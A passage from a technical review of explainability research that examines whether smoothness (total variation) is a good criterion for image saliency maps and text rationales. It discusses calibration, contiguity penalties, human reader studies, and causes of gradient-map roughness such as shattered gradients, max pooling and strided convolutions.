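Scafarto and colleagues obtained smoother maps by changing only a classifier's confidence. One of their two calibration methods, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This lowers an overconfident network's confidence without changing which class ranks first. For a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.04. Scafarto and colleagues then compared maps before and after calibration for 2,500 test images from each of three datasets.

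The total variation of the foreground fell most, by about a factor of ten, for a method called Meaningful Perturbation. This method looks for a mask m, with values between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep), that minimises

λ Σ(1 − m_i) + β TV(m) + F(x·m).

The first term discourages hiding much of the image. The middle term is the total variation of the mask, so the method already minimises nearly the same quantity that the experiment measures. The last term is the probability of the class once the mask has hidden part of the image. Calibration changes the size of this term relative to the other two, which could change how smooth the mask is even though the network has learned nothing new. Calibration had little effect on gradient methods, which have none of these terms.

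Calibration also improved the deletion scores of Meaningful Perturbation and RISE, which is some evidence that it did more than make the maps prettier. But Scafarto and colleagues acknowledge that their deletion test seems to favour methods that highlight regions over those that highlight fine detail. If so, a smoother map may score better for that reason alone.

Scafarto and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the maps they call "more human readable". Goh and colleagues say that noise makes maps harder to interpret, but they did not test this with readers either.

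### How recent papers score image maps

Few recent papers on image maps score smoothness, and those that do mostly use something other than plain total variation. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* multiplies each change in the map by exp(−10g), where g is the size of the image's change at the same place. A jump in the map therefore counts in full where the image is flat, but for only 5 per cent where the brightness changes by 0.3. This reduces the penalty on outlines that follow real objects. However, a map that simply copied the photograph, without any reference to the network, would also score well, because it would change only where the photograph does. The paper treats the score as a diagnostic to read alongside deletion results, and cautions that no single measure proves the quality of an explanation.

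Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure the spatial frequency of attribution maps. They replace each map's scores with their ranks, so that a few extreme values cannot dominate, and compute the map's power at each frequency. The "expected frequency" is the average frequency weighted by power. For a simple wave, doubling the number of cycles doubles both this average and the total variation.

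For a ResNet50 classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images, the expected frequency (in ten-thousandths) was 0.263 for the plain gradient, 0.253 for Integrated Gradients, 0.247 for SmoothGrad and 0.294 for Guided Backpropagation. The published value for Grad-CAM is 1.133, but its listed difference from the plain gradient is 0.130, which implies a value of 0.133. That would make its maps by far the smoothest.

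Mehrpanah and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by that difference. As with Tadesse and colleagues' version of faithfulness, any smoothing of the plain gradient counts as a loss, even if it removes only random error. The measure also ignores position. Shifting a map so that its highlights wrap around to the opposite side of the image leaves its frequencies unchanged, so the shifted map would count as equally faithful.

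Other recent work reports no smoothness score at all. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a relative of Grad-CAM, reports deletion, insertion and three measures of overlap with the marked object. The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) lists deletion and insertion, a check that the highest score falls on the object, a check that the map changes when the network is randomised, and visual inspection. Even Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, who add a blurring step inside the network to get more coherent maps, score sparsity, stability and faithfulness instead. (They did also run a study with 65 people.)

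Standard toolkits and benchmarks leave total variation out too. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists 35 measures in six categories. The category for complexity contains three: Sparseness, which measures how unequally the scores are distributed; Complexity, which is their entropy; and Effective Complexity, which counts the scores that matter. The tutorial dates from 2022, but newer benchmarks make similar choices:

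- *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) uses the same three complexity measures.
- *xai_evals* (2025) presents a toolkit that counts the features with non-zero scores.
- *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks in 2026, uses Sparseness alone.
- *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, uses four measures of how concentrated the scores are.

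None of these complexity measures compares neighbouring features. If nine pixels share all the attribution equally, the entropy is ln 9, or about 2.2, whether they form a 3 by 3 block or are scattered across the image. Total variation is three times as high when they are scattered. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) notes that a uniform map has the highest possible entropy, so the map with the lowest total variation gets the worst complexity score.

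## Text: neighbouring words and how people read highlights

With text, researchers can fairly easily test whether fragmentation hinders readers. They can show people only the words that an attribution method picked, either as whole phrases or as scattered words, and ask what the full text said.

### The contiguity penalty

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a text model that shows which words it uses. It consists of two neural networks trained together. The first, a selector, gives each word t a value z(t) of 1 (keep) or 0 (hide). The second, a predictor, sees only the kept words, which the paper calls the rationale. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty:

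λ₁ × (number of kept words) + λ₂ × Σ |z(t) − z(t−1)|

The first term keeps the rationale short. The second is the total variation of the selection. Each separate phrase adds 2 to this total, or less if the phrase is at the edge of the text.

Suppose the model predicts a beer's appearance rating from the sentence "The foam was thin but the colour was really quite lovely throughout". The table compares two selections of four words. The last column uses λ₂ = 2λ₁, as Lei and colleagues did in their beer experiments.

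| Kept words | z | Sum of differences | Whole penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| was really quite lovely | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 2 | 8λ₁ |
| foam, thin, colour, lovely | 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 8 | 20λ₁ |

With λ₁ at 0.0003, a typical value in those experiments, the penalty for the scattered selection is 0.0036 higher. For comparison, a predictor given whole reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087, on ratings scaled from 0 to 1. The scattered words must therefore improve the prediction considerably to offset their higher penalty. In this sentence they might, because they include the complaint about the foam.

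Lei and colleagues tested the model on about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96 per cent of the words the model kept came from the right sentences, compared with 81 per cent for a model that picked words by attention weights. The selector therefore finds the right topic, but these scores don't measure whether phrases are easier to read, because any word in the right sentence counts as correct. The paper reports no test with readers.

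*SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) limits the number of words kept and encourages phrases by rewarding each pair of adjacent kept words. If every pair earns the same reward, this ranks selections of equal length in the same order as the penalty does, except when a phrase is at the edge of the text. In the table, the contiguous selection has three adjacent pairs and the scattered one has none.

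### Phrases against scattered words

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence from readers. Its system, FRESH, selects words and trains a predictor in separate steps. One network reads whole texts, and its attention weights or gradients give every word a score. A rule then extracts either the unbroken span of k words with the highest total score or the k highest-scoring words wherever they are. A new classifier learns the task from these extracts alone, so it cannot have used any other words.

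For the study with readers, the researchers drew 100 texts from each of two datasets, one of film reviews and the other MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. Readers decided whether a film review was positive or, for MultiRC, whether a proposed answer to a question was true. Three workers on Mechanical Turk judged each extract without seeing the rest of the text. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the extract's readability from 1 to 5. The table gives the result for phrases first, then for scattered words.

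| Texts and source of extract | Correct answers | Confidence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, random | 84% / 65% | 3.18 / 2.09 | 3.80 / 2.07 |
| Reviews, jointly trained selector | 88% / 84% | 3.39 / 2.97 | 4.17 / 2.90 |
| Reviews, FRESH | 92% / 87% | 3.31 / 3.23 | 3.88 / 3.63 |
| Passages, random | 65% / 58% | 2.85 / 2.56 | 3.49 / 2.39 |
| Passages, jointly trained selector | 57% / 66% | 2.90 / 2.45 | 3.63 / 2.19 |
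| Passages, FRESH | 69% / 65% | 2.78 / 2.60 | 3.68 / 2.50 |

Readers rated phrases as more readable in all six comparisons, usually by more than a point. But a random unbroken piece of a review scored 3.80, about the same as the extracts human annotators chose (3.82), so the readability rating is a poor measure of whether an extract contains anything useful.

Phrases also led to more correct answers in five of the six comparisons. The gain was large for random words from reviews, but for FRESH it was only four or five texts out of 100, which could be due to chance.

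The exception is the jointly trained selector on reading passages. Its phrases were much more readable than its scattered words and made readers more confident, but readers gave fewer correct answers with them. A difference of nine texts isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to treat readability or confidence as a measure of understanding.

The study also asked readers to guess the text's correct label rather than the model's prediction, which is a narrower test than whether they understood the model. Readers saw only the extract, whereas most tools highlight words within the full text. Scattered highlights probably hinder readers less when the surrounding words are visible.

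The FRESH classifiers did about as well with phrases as with scattered words. Across five datasets and two ways of scoring words, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) was 0.776 with phrases and 0.770 with scattered words. These figures don't support Jain and colleagues' statement that scattered words seem to do slightly better. The jointly trained selector did do slightly worse with phrases, averaging 0.71 against 0.73. It also tended to keep the whole text or none of it, so the researchers had to impose a fixed length. Both of those selections have a contiguity penalty of zero.

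An extract can be too short to help readers even when its words are contiguous. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a selector with the same penalty on neighbouring differences and varied how much text it kept. They showed 110 workers 10 to 50 per cent of the words in film reviews and asked them to guess whether each review was positive. At 10 per cent, workers were right 61 per cent of the time with the model's words and 63 per cent with random words, which were also kept contiguous where possible. The model's words were clearly better at 40 per cent. Because every condition favoured phrases, the experiment shows the effect of length but not of contiguity.

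### How neighbours change a word's apparent importance

In a highlighted sentence, the colour of one word can affect how people judge the next. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed Mechanical Turk workers 150 Wikipedia sentences with coloured highlights. They told the workers that a model was deciding whether each sentence stated a fact. Workers then rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

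One experiment, with 64 participants after screening, coloured the words using random scores. The other, with 36 participants, used scores from SHAP, which estimates each word's average contribution across many combinations of words. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the ratings from the word's own score, its length and other properties, and the difference between its score and each neighbour's. They counted two words as a phrase if they formed a small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, such as "ice hockey".

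The table gives the F statistic for each influence, with the p-value in brackets. A higher F statistic indicates stronger evidence for an effect.

| Influence on the rating | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| The word's own score | 580.89 (<0.0001) | 18.85 (<0.0001) |
| The word's length | 16.44 (<0.0001) | 4.43 (<0.0001) |
| Left neighbour in the same phrase | 0.51 (0.038) | 0.00 (0.49) |
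| Left neighbour outside the phrase | 1.50 (0.002) | 0.00 (0.37) |
| Right neighbour in the same phrase | 0.00 (0.578) | 1.09 (0.01) |
| Right neighbour outside the phrase | 0.47 (0.049) | 0.20 (0.06) |

These statistics show that the word's own colour dominated and that even its length had a clearer effect than its neighbours did. They don't measure how many rating points a neighbour adds or removes.

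With random scores, Jacovi and colleagues found that when a word and its left neighbour were in the same phrase, readers' ratings of the word moved towards the neighbour's score. They call this assimilation. For example, if "New" has a strong highlight and "York" a moderate one, readers tend to overrate "York". Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, called contrast, so a strong highlight on an unrelated neighbour made the rated word seem less important.

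The evidence that readers group words this way is weaker than the evidence that neighbours matter at all. Each experiment tested four neighbour effects, and only one in each remains significant after a standard correction for four tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. With random scores, that effect is contrast between unrelated words. With SHAP scores, it comes from right neighbours within a phrase, which pulled the ratings of faintly highlighted words towards the neighbour's score but pushed the ratings of moderately highlighted words away from it. However, the researchers found similar patterns for random scores when they changed the definition of a phrase.

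If the effects are real, readers perceive a different map from the one on the screen. Assimilation reduces the perceived differences between words in the same phrase, and contrast exaggerates those between unrelated words. A sum of differences treats both kinds of neighbour the same way.

Giving every word in a phrase the same score would remove the differences that readers misjudge, but it could make the map wrong. Suppose the map for a model that screens job applications evenly highlights "her excellent record in sales". The highlight is easy to read and would help show which part of the application mattered. But someone checking for discrimination needs to know whether the model relied on "her", and the map doesn't show that.

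Designers could also correct the display instead of the scores. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), an earlier study with a similar design, found that word length and repeated exposure distort readers' ratings, and it presents two methods that can correct for this. It also found that a word's rating depends on how its score relates to the other scores in the sentence, but the two methods don't address this.

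### Words that belong together but stand apart

Grammar often separates words that form one unit of meaning. Rohanian, Taslimipoor and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap*, studied verbal expressions whose meaning depends on several words together, such as "put on" in "put one of the blue masks on". In their data, other words interrupted 15 per cent of these expressions in English, 21 per cent in Persian, 38 per cent in German and 44 per cent in French. (The share varies between samples, and was 32 per cent in the English texts they used for development.)

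If a model relies on such an expression, a correct explanation has to be in two pieces, which the contiguity penalty discourages. Filling a gap of g words adds gλ₁ to the length term but reduces the contiguity term by 2λ₂, because two pieces become one. With λ₂ at twice λ₁, that reduction is 4λ₁, so filling any gap shorter than four words lowers the total penalty. For "made a great effort", highlighting all four words gives a lower penalty (8λ₁) than highlighting only "made" and "effort" (10λ₁). In "put one of the blue masks on", the gap is five words long, so leaving it open gives a slightly lower penalty (10λ₁ against 11λ₁). The selector may still produce a different highlight if the extra words change the prediction.

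The gap can be much longer when the task is to compare two texts. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The decisive link was between "has a" in one sentence and "available" in the other. A method that can only join neighbouring words cannot group these words without including everything in between.

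Their own method starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups that interact most, where two groups interact if hiding one changes the attribution of the other. They compared it with a version that could merge only neighbouring groups. In a deletion test, the classifier's accuracy fell faster with the unrestricted groups, on both datasets and at every percentage of words they tried. By this test, requiring groups to be contiguous made the explanations less faithful.

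This is compatible with FRESH, where using phrases barely reduces accuracy. FRESH trains a new classifier on the extracts, which can learn to work with phrases, whereas Ju and colleagues were explaining a finished network that may already rely on words that are far apart. Requiring phrases is therefore riskier when the aim is to explain how an existing model works.

### Recent work on language models

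Highlighting whole phrases can also prevent misreadings that single words would cause. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a negative film review in which the decisive words were "very little positive". One attribution method, Grad-ELLM, highlighted the whole phrase, while others tended to highlight "positive" or words near it. A reader who saw only "positive" would think the review was favourable.

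One compromise is to keep each span of text contiguous but allow links between distant spans. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes methods that score interactions between whole spans instead of single words. Such methods could link "has a" to "available".

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead lets people divide a text into segments themselves and see how much each segment affected a language model's answer. In one example, the model advised against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare, because the customer doesn't eat raw meat. Scoring whole sentences gave a fidelity of 0.77, based on deletion and insertion tests. When the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", fidelity rose to 0.96. The smaller segments also showed that the model had picked up the key fact.

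Ten people made explanations with the tool, and four experts then compared some of these with the output of two automatic methods. The experts preferred the human-made version 64 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for MExGen and 8 per cent for PartitionSHAP. Boyle and colleagues suggest that people divide text by meaning, while automatic methods produce unnatural groups of words. Total variation does not reflect this difference, because highlighting "want to eat" adds the same amount to it as highlighting "eat raw meat".

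Highlights can also make readers too trusting. *HoT* (2025) asked people to check language models' answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. Highlighting the supporting facts made people about 15 seconds faster, but also more inclined to believe the answer. With highlights, they judged 84 per cent of correct answers accurately but only 55 per cent of incorrect ones. The experiment did not compare highlighted phrases with highlighted scattered words, so it cannot show whether more readable highlights make this problem worse.

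Some researchers still assume that contiguous highlights make explanations easier to read. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce masks over DNA sequences that a language model had classified by type of organism. The training penalised differences in mask values between neighbouring tokens, each of which covers six letters of DNA. The masks usually formed three or four blocks, with an average length of 51 tokens out of about 250. Berman and colleagues call them "substantially more interpretable" than LIME's scattered highlights, but base this on an example, not a test with readers.

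With the graded masks, the classifier was 98 per cent accurate at the broadest level of classification, against 99 per cent with the full sequence. Rounding every mask value to 0 or 1 produced plain highlighted blocks, which are the easiest to read, but accuracy fell to 76 per cent. The blocks therefore left out much of the information needed for classification.

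## Roughness in gradient maps: artefact or true report of the network

Scattered high scores in a gradient map may be artefacts, which smoothing would reduce. But the network may really depend on scattered pixels, and then smoothing hides that dependence and total variation penalises a correct map. Smilkov and colleagues raised both possibilities when they introduced SmoothGrad in 2017. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still described the question as unresolved in 2025.

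Each score in a gradient map is an exact derivative, so it accurately measures how the output responds to a tiny change in one pixel. The dispute is about whether these derivatives also show how the output responds to larger changes, such as covering the pixel.

A rectifier, max(0, z), and its rounded version, softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), can have nearly the same output but different slopes. With β = 10, their outputs never differ by more than 0.07, but at z = 0 the rectifier's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while softplus has a slope of ½. A network with many rectifiers can therefore have derivatives that fluctuate sharply while its output hardly changes. Smilkov and colleagues saw one pixel's derivative vary widely between indistinguishable images, all of which the network classified correctly.

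### A corner that carries no information

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether gradient maps can highlight useless pixels. They covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of random values and trained a network on the result. The patch was identical in every image, so it could not help to distinguish the classes. The gradient maps still gave it non-zero scores, and Kim and colleagues concluded that such maps can be untruthful.

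However, a patch that is useless for the task can still affect the network. Because the patch never changed during training, nothing in training made the network insensitive to changes there. If altering the patch would change the output, the gradient is right. Kim and colleagues attribute noisy maps to networks that don't filter out irrelevant features. They caution that their result does not show that all the noise falls on irrelevant features.

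They then ran a test that avoids showing a network unnatural images. They replaced the highest-scored pixels with a constant, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If the ranking is good, replacing these pixels should reduce accuracy a lot. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.557 for the plain gradient, 0.554 for SmoothGrad and 0.556 for a random ranking, so SmoothGrad's averaging did little to improve the choice of pixels.

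### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) explain why derivatives can fluctuate so much. They built untrained networks that take one number and return another, with 200 rectifiers per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise.

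The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network on which every rectifier is active. In the mathematical model, each input activates half the units in a layer, and any two inputs both activate a quarter of them, so half the units active for one input are also active for the other. The correlation between the two gradients therefore halves with each layer. After L layers it is 1/2^L, which is about 3 per cent for five layers and less than one in ten million for 24.

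This effect is weaker in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. With suitable rescaling between layers, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

This explains why averaging over noisy copies works. Suppose the gradients at n copies have equal variance and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average, as a fraction of the original variance, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

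Averaging 50 copies reduces the standard deviation to 14 per cent of its original size if ρ is 0, but only to 84 per cent if ρ is 0.7, because averaging cannot remove what the copies have in common. When the noise is too weak to move the copies out of the image's linear zone, ρ is close to 1 and averaging barely reduces the standard deviation.

However, shattering does not fully explain rough maps. The theory is about how gradients differ between inputs, while total variation measures how pixels differ within one map. The theory also describes untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that adding skip connections, which should reduce shattering, slightly increased the fine detail in gradient maps.

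### Pooling layers as a source of artefacts

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, make the main case that the roughness is an artefact. They measured the spatial frequencies in maps of 1,000 images and found more high-frequency content in gradient maps than in maps from methods such as RISE, which use only the network's output. They then followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet50 and found that high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer.

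A typical max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each block of 2 by 2 pixels. In the backward pass, the pixel with that value receives the whole gradient and the other three receive zero. If the incoming gradient is 1 everywhere and the largest value is always at the top left of its block, the result is a grid of isolated ones with a total variation of about 1 per pixel. Average pooling would give all four pixels ¼, and the total variation would be zero.

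Replacing max pooling with average pooling greatly reduced the high frequencies. An untrained ResNet50 had nearly the same frequency profile as a trained one, which suggests the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training.

But the zeros are correct derivatives. A tiny change to a pixel that is not the largest in its block has no effect on the pooled value, which changes only if the pixel becomes the largest.

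Muzellec and colleagues also used the gradient to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. Removing the high frequencies from the gradient barely increased the prediction error, whereas replacing the gradient with zeros or noise increased it much more. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative, but this depends on the changes tested. If a change brightens the whole image, the fine positive and negative fluctuations in the gradient cancel, so filtering them out makes no difference to the prediction.

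### What filtering improves

Their method, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the map. For each combination of network and attribution method, they chose the cut-off that gave the best faithfulness on 1,280 images and tested it on another 1,280. They define faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The table gives the scores before and after filtering.

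| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |

On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.41 but took 13 times as long as filtered SmoothGrad. Filtering improved most gradient methods but made Integrated Gradients worse on ConvNeXt. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) points out that FORGrad is limited because it uses the same cut-off for every image and can only suppress high frequencies.

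Nearly all the improvement is in finding pixels that restore a prediction when inserted, rather than pixels whose deletion destroys it. When the tests used random noise as the baseline, filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. Of the seven gradient methods tested, six improved on insertion and only one on deletion.

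To check whether insertion simply favours smooth maps, Muzellec and colleagues scored 1,000 random smooth blobs, then scattered each blob's pixels across the image and scored the results. They also used μFidelity, which picks random sets of pixels and correlates their attribution scores with the fall in the network's output when those pixels are removed.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Faithfulness | μFidelity |
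|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random smooth blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Same pixels, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

Neither random map contains information about the network, so the differences between their scores show how a map's shape affects each test. Deletion and μFidelity give clearly better scores to scattered maps. Insertion scores blobs better by only 0.008, much less than the improvement from filtering, so smoothness alone does not explain that improvement.

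However, the control's blobs were in random places, so it cannot show whether a smooth map in roughly the right place has an unfair advantage over a scattered map in the same place, which is the comparison that matters for FORGrad.

Newer methods still treat fine detail mainly as noise. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the path from the baseline to the image so that coarse structure appears first and fine detail last.

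### Replacing strided layers

Strided convolutions produce a similar pattern. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image. With a stride of 2, the grid moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only some of the weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a uniform 16 by 16 pixel image and the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at every fourth pixel and 1 elsewhere. Its total variation is about 1.9 per pixel, even though the image has no structure.

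Averaging this gradient over four one-pixel shifts gives ½ everywhere, with a total variation of zero. Herdt and colleagues tried three ways to achieve a similar effect in real networks:

- **Backward hook.** This averages four shifted copies of the gradient at each strided layer. It does not affect the network's predictions.
- **Forward hook.** This runs each strided layer on four shifted inputs and averages the results, which changes the predictions too.
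- **Surrogate.** This replaces each strided layer with two ordinary convolutions and a shrinking step between them, trained to reproduce the original layer's output.

They left the first strided layer unchanged and computed maps for the network's hidden layers. The table shows the average reduction in total variation for the plain gradient and for DeepLift, a method that compares each unit's activation with its value on a baseline input. The insertion and deletion results are for DeepLift, and the last two columns give accuracy on ImageNet.

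| Version | Cut in variation, gradient | Cut in variation, DeepLift | Insertion | Deletion | ResNet34 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | – | 73.3% | 76.2% |
| Surrogate | 12.6% | 10.5% | 2.1% better | 11.8% worse | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| Backward hook | 19.5% | 13.9% | 0.8% better | 16.2% worse | 73.3% | 76.2% |
| Forward hook | 21.8% | 17.2% | 7.0% worse | 44.2% worse | 53.3% | 73.0% |

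Deletion scores worsened as the maps became smoother. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may rely more on some pixels than on others because of its strided layers. If so, the checkerboard partly reflected how the network used the pixels. The checkerboard accounts for only part of the roughness, since at least 78 per cent of the total variation remained on average.

It is also unclear which network these maps explain. The forward hook lowered ResNet34's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the resulting maps describe a much worse classifier. The backward hook keeps the original network's activations but changes how gradients are passed back, so its map is generally not the exact gradient of either network.

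The surrogate is closer to the original. For the two standard ImageNet networks, the differences in probability across all 1,000 classes added up to less than 0.1 on average. But as softplus shows, two functions can have nearly the same output and very different derivatives, so similar predictions do not prove that the surrogate relies on the same pixels. SmoothGrad has the same problem, because its signed average is the gradient of a blurred model, as Sarpong and Commey showed.

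### Expected frequency and total variation

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that rough maps reflect the network itself. Their expected frequency is the average of a map's spatial frequencies, weighted by power. The table compares it with total variation for four of the eight-step maps used earlier. For simplicity, the table leaves out the ranking step and each map's average level.

| Map | Total variation | Expected frequency (cycles per map) |
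|---|---|---|
| Hump: 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.07 |
| Block: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.38 |
| Spike: 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2.29 |
| Scattered: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 3.20 |

The scattered map scores as the roughest on both measures, but expected frequency is also higher for maps with steep sides and narrow peaks. Total variation is more sensitive to faint noise. Suppose a map contains one slow wave, and we add a ripple with a tenth of the height and 50 times the frequency. Total variation rises about fivefold. Expected frequency rises only from 1 to 1.5, because power depends on the square of the height, so the ripple has 1 per cent of the wave's power.

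### From sharp transitions to rough maps

Mehrpanah and colleagues' theorem links the gradient map to how sharply the network's output changes as pixel values change. It applies to images, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The sharper the network's transitions, the more slowly the power of its gradient map fades towards high spatial frequencies. The argument goes roughly as follows:

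1. Approximate the trained network by a sum of bumps, each centred on a training image. In a rectifier network, these bumps have sharp peaks.
2. The slope of a bump changes abruptly at its peak.
3. Move along a row of pixels in the image to be explained. Its difference in brightness from a training image changes gradually and, at some point, passes through zero.
4. At that point the slope changes abruptly, so the gradient map has a jump. Jumps contain a lot of high-frequency power.

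The approximation comes from the theory of extremely wide networks, and the proof considers a single training image. The theorem also doesn't predict total variation, because the rate at which power fades depends on whether the map has jumps, not on how many. Power can fade at the same rate in a map with one sharp edge and a map with a thousand, but the second could have a total variation hundreds of times higher.

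### Networks with smoother rectifiers

To test the theory, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that were identical except that softplus units with various values of β replaced the rectifiers. They used plain convolutional networks on three image datasets and stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy. Expected frequency rose with β on all three datasets, so sharper units gave rougher maps.

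For networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient's expected frequency (in ten-thousandths) was 0.390 with rectifiers and 0.202 with the β = 0.9 activation. Applying SmoothGrad to the rectifier network reduced it only to 0.286. The two networks differed only in their activation function, so pooling cannot explain the difference between them.

The smoother networks reached lower accuracy when Mehrpanah and colleagues let training continue. This may mean that sharp transitions help classification, but softplus networks are also harder to train. The theory failed for vision transformers, where one with rectifiers had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than one with a smoother activation function (0.248).

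Training also affects roughness, so the architecture cannot be the only cause of rough maps, even though untrained networks have them too. *SAM* (2020) found that classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to fool them) have smooth gradient maps that follow the object's shape. A robust ResNet50 in Herdt and colleagues' study was also less accurate than the standard one, at 57.9 per cent against 76.2.

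### The explanation gap

If a smoothed map is the gradient of some surrogate network, we can ask how far that surrogate is from the original. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the two networks' gradients, summed over the data. The surrogate is usually unknown, so they estimate the gap by the change in expected frequency.

SmoothGrad produced a gap of 0.104 on the Imagenette network with rectifiers, but only 0.005 on the network with β = 0.9, because its maps had little fine detail left to remove. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore recommend changing the network instead of smoothing its maps afterwards.

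The gap cannot settle the dispute, though, because any smoothing of the plain gradient registers as a loss, while some other changes barely register. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input and so measures something different from the gradient, yet its gap on the rectifier network was just 0.007.

### Maps from independently trained networks

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied how much a map depends on which images the network was trained on. They proved an upper bound on this instability that falls as SmoothGrad's noise level σ rises. A second bound, on the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient, grows in proportion to σ. They call this a trade-off between stability and fidelity. "Fidelity" here means closeness to the plain gradient, so it favours the rough map by definition, as the explanation gap does.

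They also trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the 500 highest-scored pixels in each network's map. The overlap (shared pixels as a fraction of all pixels in either set) was 0.061 for the plain gradient and 0.122 for SmoothGrad. The maps shared roughly 57 of these pixels before smoothing and 109 after, while random choices in a 224 by 224 pixel image would share about 5.

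Averaging therefore removes much of what differs between the networks and less of what they share. This is some evidence that the removed part is noise, but two networks trained on different photographs may rely on different pixels. Ye and Farnia conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why a particular network made a mistake needs fidelity, while someone using networks to learn about the data needs stability.

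### What each side has shown

The two sides' findings are compatible. Pooling and strided layers add a pattern to gradient maps regardless of what the network has learned, but these layers are part of the network, and the pattern correctly describes how the network's output responds to tiny changes in the input. The softplus experiment shows that roughness comes from the network's function, but it doesn't show that the network's predictions depend on the scattered pixels.

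Whether smoothing helps therefore depends on the size of the input changes the user cares about. A rough map is right for studying tiny changes, including adversarial ones. Moderate averaging is reasonable for finding the regions that support a prediction, since it improved SmoothTaylor's perturbation scores, although heavier smoothing made them worse.

A more direct test would change only the scattered high-scoring pixels, by realistic amounts, and compare the effect with that of changing equally scattered random pixels. Muzellec and colleagues' control comes closest to this. On deletion, the plain gradient scored 0.127 and the random scattered maps 0.138, so the gradient's high-scoring pixels were only slightly more important than random ones. This favours the artefact explanation, although removing pixels gives limited evidence about the effect of smaller changes.

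## Masks and models optimised to give smooth maps

Researchers also use total variation as a penalty when optimising a mask over one input or when training a network. The mask penalty affects only the explanation, but the training penalty changes the network, so the resulting smooth map may describe that network accurately.

### Learned masks for images

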